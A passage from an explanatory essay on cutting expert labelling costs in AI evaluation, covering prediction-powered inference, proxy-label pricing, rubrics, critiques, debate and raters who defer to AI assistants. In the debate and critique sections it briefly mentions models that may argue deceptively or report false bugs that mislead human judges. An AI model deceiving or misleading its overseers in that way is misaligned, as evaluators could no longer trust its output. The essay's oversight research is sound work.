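These models are all obsolete, and a current model would judge Llama 2 7B far better than GPT-4 did. The theorem still applies, however, because it depends on how the proxy's mistakes compare with those of the tested model. Better judges help evaluators test older or cheaper models, which Dorner and colleagues note are worth testing because many companies use them to save money. For a model as good as the judge, the limit is the same as in 2024.

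Earlier attempts at this kind of correction also produced small savings. According to Dorner and colleagues, Chaganty and colleagues improved efficiency by only about 10 percent with the automatic metrics available in 2018. Later studies that used PPI to evaluate language models rarely gained more than 50 percent in effective sample size and never reached 100 percent.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often care more about the gap between two models than about either score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* works out the saving for this case. If both models have answered the same items, the share of human labels that a cheap metric can save is again a squared correlation, this time between the models' difference in human score on each item and their difference in metric score.

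On five sets of machine translations from 2022 and 2023, the best metric for each set reduced the number of human labels needed by 9 to 19 percent (a τ of 1.10 to 1.23). The same metrics looked excellent by the usual standard, which correlates each system's average metric score over the whole test with its average human score. Those correlations were between 0.94 and 0.99.

A metric can rank whole systems correctly while revealing little about any one translation, because averaging over a thousand or more texts cancels most of its mistakes on individual texts. PPI needs the information about individual translations. Raters' random errors also weaken the match between metric and human scores at that level, since no metric can predict them, and the study did not model disagreement between raters.

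Skipping the correction and relying on a metric alone was also unsafe. The metric-only 95 percent intervals for GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 percent of the time.

Evaluators can often save more by having people judge both systems on the same texts. Across the study's six datasets, using different texts for each system increased the variance of the human-only comparison by 16 to 181 percent on average, so using the same texts was equivalent to having 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels. On four of the five sets above, this gain was larger than the best metric's, and it required no extra labels.

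Dorner and colleagues point out that the best PPI weight for comparing two models can differ from the best weight for estimating each model's own score. Choosing a separate weight for each pair makes each comparison more precise but gives a model several estimated scores. The comparisons may then contradict one another, with model A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

### What a cheap label may cost

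So far the proxy labels have been free. To include their price, one can use a design from survey research called two-phase sampling, in which every item gets a cheap measurement and a random subset also gets an expensive one. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, applies it to LLM judges. If N answers have a proxy label and n of those also have an expert label, Kim's formula for the variance can be rearranged as

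variance = σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N],

where σ² is the variance of a single expert label. The share of the variation that the proxy predicts, ρ², shrinks with the number of proxy labels. The rest shrinks only with the number of expert labels.

Kim uses the formula to plan studies. If 200 expert labels alone would give the desired precision and ρ² is 0.70, 65 are enough when an LLM judge also marks 2,000 answers. Each further judge label helps less, and at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 expert labels are needed however many the judge adds. For Model A's raters, the minimum is 192.

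Now let c be the price of a proxy label as a fraction of the price of an expert label. The total cost, counted in expert labels, is n + cN. For a given precision, the cost is lowest when

N/n = √(ρ² / (c(1 − ρ²))),

and it is then (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√c)² times the cost of using experts alone. Proxy labels are worth buying only if this is less than 1, which means

c < ((1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / ρ)².

An equivalent condition is ρ² > 4c/(1 + c)². When ρ² is small, the highest worthwhile price for a cheap label is roughly ρ²/4 times the price of an expert label. That highest price is about 1/100 of the expert price for Model A's raters and about 1/6 for a proxy with a ρ² of 0.5, the largest ρ² that the factor-two limit allows.

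*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best proportion of expert labels for a version of PPI that gives the cheap labels full weight. If the cheap labels are first rescaled to predict the expert's verdicts as well as possible, its formula gives the same ratio of N to n. Without rescaling, the cheap labels are useless once their mean squared error reaches the variance of the expert labels. For Model A's raters, the mean squared error is 0.195, far above the variance of 0.09.

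Actual prices vary widely. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. The crowd workers who checked hotel advertisements for Schmidtová and colleagues could earn up to £12.60 (about $17) an hour. If an oncologist and a crowd worker take equally long over an answer, c is about 1/30. The table gives the saving in the total labelling budget at that price and at 1/1,000, which an automated judge might reach.

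| Proxy | ρ² | Highest worthwhile price | Saving at 1/30 | Saving at 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B's raters | 0.02 | 1/260 | none | 1% |
| Model A's raters | 0.04 | 1/100 | none | 3% |
| Rater in the first example | 0.34 | 1/10 | 15% | 31% |
| Never approves a wrong answer, 90% agreement | 0.44 | 1/7 | 25% | 41% |
| Careful rater on Model A | 0.66 | 1/4 | 46% | 63% |

If each label for Model A takes five minutes, an expert label costs about $42 and a crowd label £1.05. The 5,000 crowd labels then cost £5,250, or about $7,000, and replace between seven and eight expert labels worth about $310. Even for the rater in the first example, 5,000 crowd labels would be too many for 200 expert labels, because the best ratio at these prices is about four crowd labels for every expert label.

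Crowd workers and language models also differ in price. A language-model judge that costs 1/1,000 as much as an expert and has a ρ² of 0.34 saves 31 percent of the budget. Crowd workers who cost 1/30 as much as an expert would need a ρ² of about 0.5 to save the same amount. They can still be the better choice if they catch mistakes that the judge shares with the tested model, because the judge's ρ² is then likely to be low.

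An evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study before using any of these formulas. If the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few expert labels. A strong model can easily lead to an overestimate, since a pilot of 50 answers from Model A would contain only about five wrong ones.

### When judging is easier than doing

Theorem 6 does not apply if the proxy's verdicts are right more often than the model's answers. Dorner and colleagues expect this on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

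The professional tasks in MKA, for example, are easier to check because they have detailed criteria. Kappa is close to the correlation when both raters pass similar shares of the work, so the LLM judge's kappa of 0.91 implies a ρ² of about 0.83 and a τ of about 6. Experts had to write the criteria first, but that effort is worthwhile when evaluators use the same criteria for many models, whereas an expert's verdict on one model's answer can't be reused for the next model.

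In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, both models from 2023, in 1,073 Arena contests. The expensive verdict on each contest was the majority of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap verdict came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on contests between other models. Using both, they needed about 40 percent of the budget that expensive verdicts alone would have required to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points.

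That is a saving of more than half, but both raters were language models, and one had been trained to imitate the other. The experiment shows that a small model can substitute for a larger one, but not that either can substitute for an expert.

### Choosing which answers experts see

The factor-two limit assumes that experts label a random sample of all the answers. An evaluator can instead divide the answers into groups and send experts more from the groups where the proxy is unreliable. A judge that is weaker than the tested model overall might still be stronger in some subjects, and τ could exceed 2 there.

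Dorner and colleagues looked for such cases among the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, τ was higher within most subjects than on the whole test, but it never reached 2. τ exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama did.

Kim calculated how much stratification saves when the judge is better in one group than in another. With 500 answers in each group and ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the cheapest design that matches 200 expert labels uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Stratification usually saves little compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. The saving reached 12.9 percent when the judge was very good in one group and poor in the other (0.8 and 0.1), but was just over 2 percent when the difference was moderate (0.6 and 0.3).

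Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a more flexible rule, which sends answers to experts more often when the cheap rater is uncertain. They find that this helps most when some answers are much harder to judge than others and the rater's uncertainty indicates which ones. In a test where people had labelled whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document, the rule did only slightly better than choosing answers at random. It would often have done much better with perfect information about the cheap rater's mistakes, so the main obstacle was that the rater's uncertainty did not predict those mistakes well.

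### Graded verdicts

A proxy that gives a probability provides more information than one that gives only a pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU by scoring each answer with the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to it. This increased τ for every model they tested, but τ stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 percent less accurate than the judge.

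Graded verdicts don't remove the limit, by Theorem 10. In the theorem, each score is first converted into the share of answers with that score that are actually right. Agreement is the average probability that these converted scores give to the correct verdict. If this agreement is no higher than the model's true score, PPI again has a τ of at most 2.

Crowd labels can also be graded, by counting how many raters pass an answer. If five raters mark each of Model A's answers and err independently, τ rises from 1.04 for a single rater to 1.17 for their majority vote and 1.26 for the full count of zero to five passes. But each answer then needs five labels, so the highest price worth paying per label is about 1/90 of the price of an expert label, hardly more than the 1/100 for single labels.

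### Accepting some bias

Theorem 5 covers only unbiased methods, so an evaluator who tolerates some bias may be able to save more. Shen and colleagues found that, in the best cases, their two methods reduced the average squared error by 9 and 30 percent beyond what other corrections had already achieved. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these reductions are equivalent to having about 1.1 and 1.4 times as many expert labels.

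Unell and colleagues estimate how closely an LLM judge's scores match human scores. They give up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate to choose more representative items for experts to label. Their method draws 20 random sets of items and measures the judge's agreement with other language models on each. Experts then label the set on which that agreement is closest to its level on the full collection. This works if a set that is typical for the other models is also typical for people.

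Across 15 datasets, the method reduced the average error by 18.7 percent compared with choosing items at random, and it needed 32.5 percent fewer human labels for the same accuracy. On a medical dataset, Unell and colleagues put the saving at up to $1,041.67, about two hours of work at the top rate for oncologists. The method estimates a judge's reliability rather than a model's true score, so its results don't directly test the factor-two limit. Still, 32.5 percent fewer labels is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5.

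## Helping non-experts judge better

Accurate raters save far more expert labelling than inaccurate ones, so an evaluator may gain more by improving raters' accuracy than by hiring more raters. Methods for improving accuracy range from clearer instructions to a debate between two AI models. Different methods prevent different mistakes, and the methods that involve a model can introduce new ones.

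### Training, practice and pay

Instructions and worked examples are meant to prevent misunderstandings, such as those that led students astray on the restaurant reviews.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had Prolific workers check single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot, using trained fact-checkers' judgments as the answer key. Before starting, the workers had to take a tutorial and get every question right in a short quiz. They judged 75.1 percent of the 1,918 sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7 percent in a later one, when the pool had more practice. Practice probably explains part of this gain, but weaker workers may also have left between rounds, and there was no comparison group without practice.

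Offering a bonus for accuracy helped less. Some workers could earn an extra hour's pay if they reached 80 percent accuracy. On 280 difficult sentences, they were right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for workers without the offer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Time and reference material

Reference material can make up for missing knowledge if the rater can find and understand it. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The 280 difficult sentences were those it was least confident about. Workers who saw its search results and chosen quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for those who did their own research. Search results alone made no clear difference (68.7 percent). In the later round,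 with more practised workers, the quotations no longer helped measurably.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave raters much more time in *Confirmation bias*. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written.

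Freelancers with the list were right on 73 percent of questions and those without it on 74 percent. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75 percent. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Specialists thought that, for each question GPT-4 got wrong, at least one suggestion on the list would probably point a non-expert in the right direction. But often fewer than half of the suggestions would do so, and the freelancers had to work out which ones.

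### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of narrower questions. For a legal memo, the rater might check whether it states the deadline for an appeal and cites the right statute. Raters are then less likely to miss an omission because the writing is fluent, so a rubric should raise q, the share of wrong answers that they catch. Rubrics help less with errors that nobody foresaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that rubrics miss some fundamental errors.

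Splitting a judgement into parts also gives raters more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an answer counts as right only if all ten of its parts are right, and a rater judges each part correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. An answer with one wrong part then passes only 3 percent of the time (0.95⁹ × 0.05), so q is 0.97 for such answers. But a fully correct answer passes only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so p is 0.60. Giving credit for each part reduces the effect of a single mistake, but the score then no longer measures the share of answers that are right.

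*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared scoring answers against a rubric with choosing the better of two answers. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys judged them. The attorneys' choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores.

*SoK* objects that the prompts behind the three levels made answers better or worse in every respect at once, which favours an overall choice. Real answers differ in the issues they cover, and rubrics can record that. The rubrics had also not been checked against graded answers. Attorneys can draw on their own knowledge when they compare two answers, whereas a non-expert might just pick the better-written one. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of untested rubrics, but it is weak evidence about whether non-experts should use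 rubrics.

### Written critiques

Here a model first reads the answer and lists its faults. The rater sees the answer and the list, decides which criticisms are sound and gives a verdict. The aim is again to raise q, by catching faults that the rater would have overlooked.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who saw a model's critiques reported more faults and gave lower ratings, without taking much longer. The largest increase was in minor faults. Raters edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted. Lower ratings don't by themselves show better judgement, because a rater who fails more answers of every kind rejects more bad answers but also more good ones.

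In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and a rater who believes such a report will mark a working program as faulty. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

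### Debate

In a debate, two models, often copies of the same one, defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, in the hope that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it. If so, debate should protect judges from the kind of one-sided argument that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

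The early experiments gave debaters a text that the judges could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas stronger single advisers made them less accurate. These judges lacked information, which a debater can supply by quoting the text. Judges who lack skill, such as the mathematical training needed to follow a proof, are harder to help.

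*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. The judges were 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. They could question the two debaters, both GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (from 61.4 to 60.0 percent).

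The result of this comparison depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that judges were right in 84 percent of sessions with a correct adviser and 37 percent of those with a wrong one. If judges had responded in the same way to an adviser that was right on 90 percent of claims, they would have been right 79 percent of the time, more often than after a debate. Debate would do better only if the adviser were right less than about 70 percent of the time. An adviser that is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for a model that may be trying to deceive, but a pessimistic one for an ordinary assistant.

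Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. They had about half of the judges in each group start with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy.

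The first rise is statistically significant, but judges who started at 41.3 percent would have reached about 50 by guessing at random. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the gap between their final scores could also be due to chance. Combining several judges' answers helped more. Majority votes were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When judges instead discussed the debate in small groups, the discussion did not improve accuracy (63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after).

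Other experiments found no overall benefit. Jain and colleagues showed some workers two fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, and these workers were right 64.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than those without help. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about problems on which it was right 75 percent of the time. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time, and the others 69 percent. The arguments did help when the model was wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of the arguments and the order of the speakers shifted human verdicts, whichever side was right.

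### Raters who inherit the assistant's mistakes

A rater who relies on an assistant will be wrong more often where the assistant is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured this on the 280 difficult sentences, where the AI fact-checker's own verdict was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

| What workers saw | Workers' accuracy, all sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
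| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers far more accurate when the AI was right and far less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Workers relied on the AI despite repeated warnings that it could be mistaken, and the bonus for accuracy did not reduce their reliance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant.

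When raters rely on the same assistant, their labels also look better than they are. If two raters with p = 0.90 and q = 0.70 independently mark answers from a model that is right 80 percent of the time, each is right on 86 percent of the answers, and they agree with each other on 77 percent. If both instead copy an assistant with the same p and q on the same random half of the answers, each is still right on 86 percent, but they agree on 89 percent. A majority vote of five such raters would be right on 96 percent of answers without the assistant and only 91 percent with it.

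In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (2023), people who saw a language model's evaluations tended to move towards them, which raised agreement and removed outlying scores. An outlying score may come from a careless rater or from the only rater who noticed an error. Similarly, in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

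One precaution is to collect raters' own verdicts before showing them a model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their writers, used this procedure. The output could still help raters notice evidence they had missed, such as the clue about diet in an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The first verdicts remain available for comparison, though raters may put less effort into them if they expect help.

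Another option is to divide the work between the AI and the workers. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence exceeded 62 percent and used the workers' majority vote for the remaining 280 sentences. The combined verdicts were right on 89.3 percent of all sentences, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for the workers' vote alone. Giving workers the quotations raised the figure to 91.3 percent, although some of these workers had also had more practice. The researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

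### Testing raters with and without help

Agreement can't reveal whether help has made raters more accurate, so an evaluator needs test items with known answers. A suitable test has four steps:

1. Take answers from the model under test and have experts settle which are right, without seeing the assistant's output.
2. Run the assistant on these answers and sort them into four groups: right answers that it approves, right answers that it rejects, wrong answers that it rejects and wrong answers that it approves. Include plenty from the two groups where it is mistaken, even if they are rare in ordinary work.
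3. Assign raters at random to work with or without the assistant, and hide the test items among their ordinary ones. Both sets of raters should judge the same items.
4. Calculate p and q separately for each set of raters, giving each group of items the weight it has in ordinary work.

The assistant's mistakes should be ones it made naturally, since deliberately planted mistakes may be easier to spot. If it approves a share a of right answers and rejects a share c of wrong ones, the assisted raters' rates are

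p = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀,

q = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀,

where p₁ and q₁ are the raters' rates on items the assistant judges correctly, and p₀ and q₀ their rates on items it misjudges.

Suppose unaided raters pass 90 percent of right answers (p = 0.90) and reject 70 percent of wrong ones (q = 0.70), as in the first example. Suppose also that the assistant approves 95 percent of right answers and rejects 60 percent of wrong ones. With its help, raters pass 97 percent of the right answers the assistant approves and 70 percent of the right answers it rejects, so p rises to 0.96. They reject 92 percent of the wrong answers the assistant rejects but only 35 percent of the wrong answers it approves, so q falls slightly, to 0.69.

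For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the raters' accuracy rises from 86 to 90 percent, and τ, the factor by which their labels effectively enlarge an expert sample, rises from 1.5 to 1.9. But the raters improve only on the model's right answers, which overall accuracy does not show. As a result, the model's score goes from 78 percent, two points too low, to almost 83 percent, nearly three points too high.

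The separate rates also show what could happen with a different model. Suppose the next model is also right 80 percent of the time but shares mistakes with the assistant, which therefore rejects only 30 percent of the model's wrong answers. If raters rely on the assistant as before, q falls to 0.52 and the model scores 86 percent. Raters without help would give a more accurate score if their own p and q stayed the same. Evaluators should therefore be especially careful when the assistant and the model under test are closely related.

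The test should also score the assistant's verdicts on their own, because if assisted raters do no better than the assistant alone, paying them adds no accuracy. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data and found that, on MMLU questions, people were less accurate when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can beat the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't.

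Evaluators should repeat the test as raters gain experience. In Jain and colleagues' later round, experienced workers were significantly less accurate when shown the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence than when working without help.
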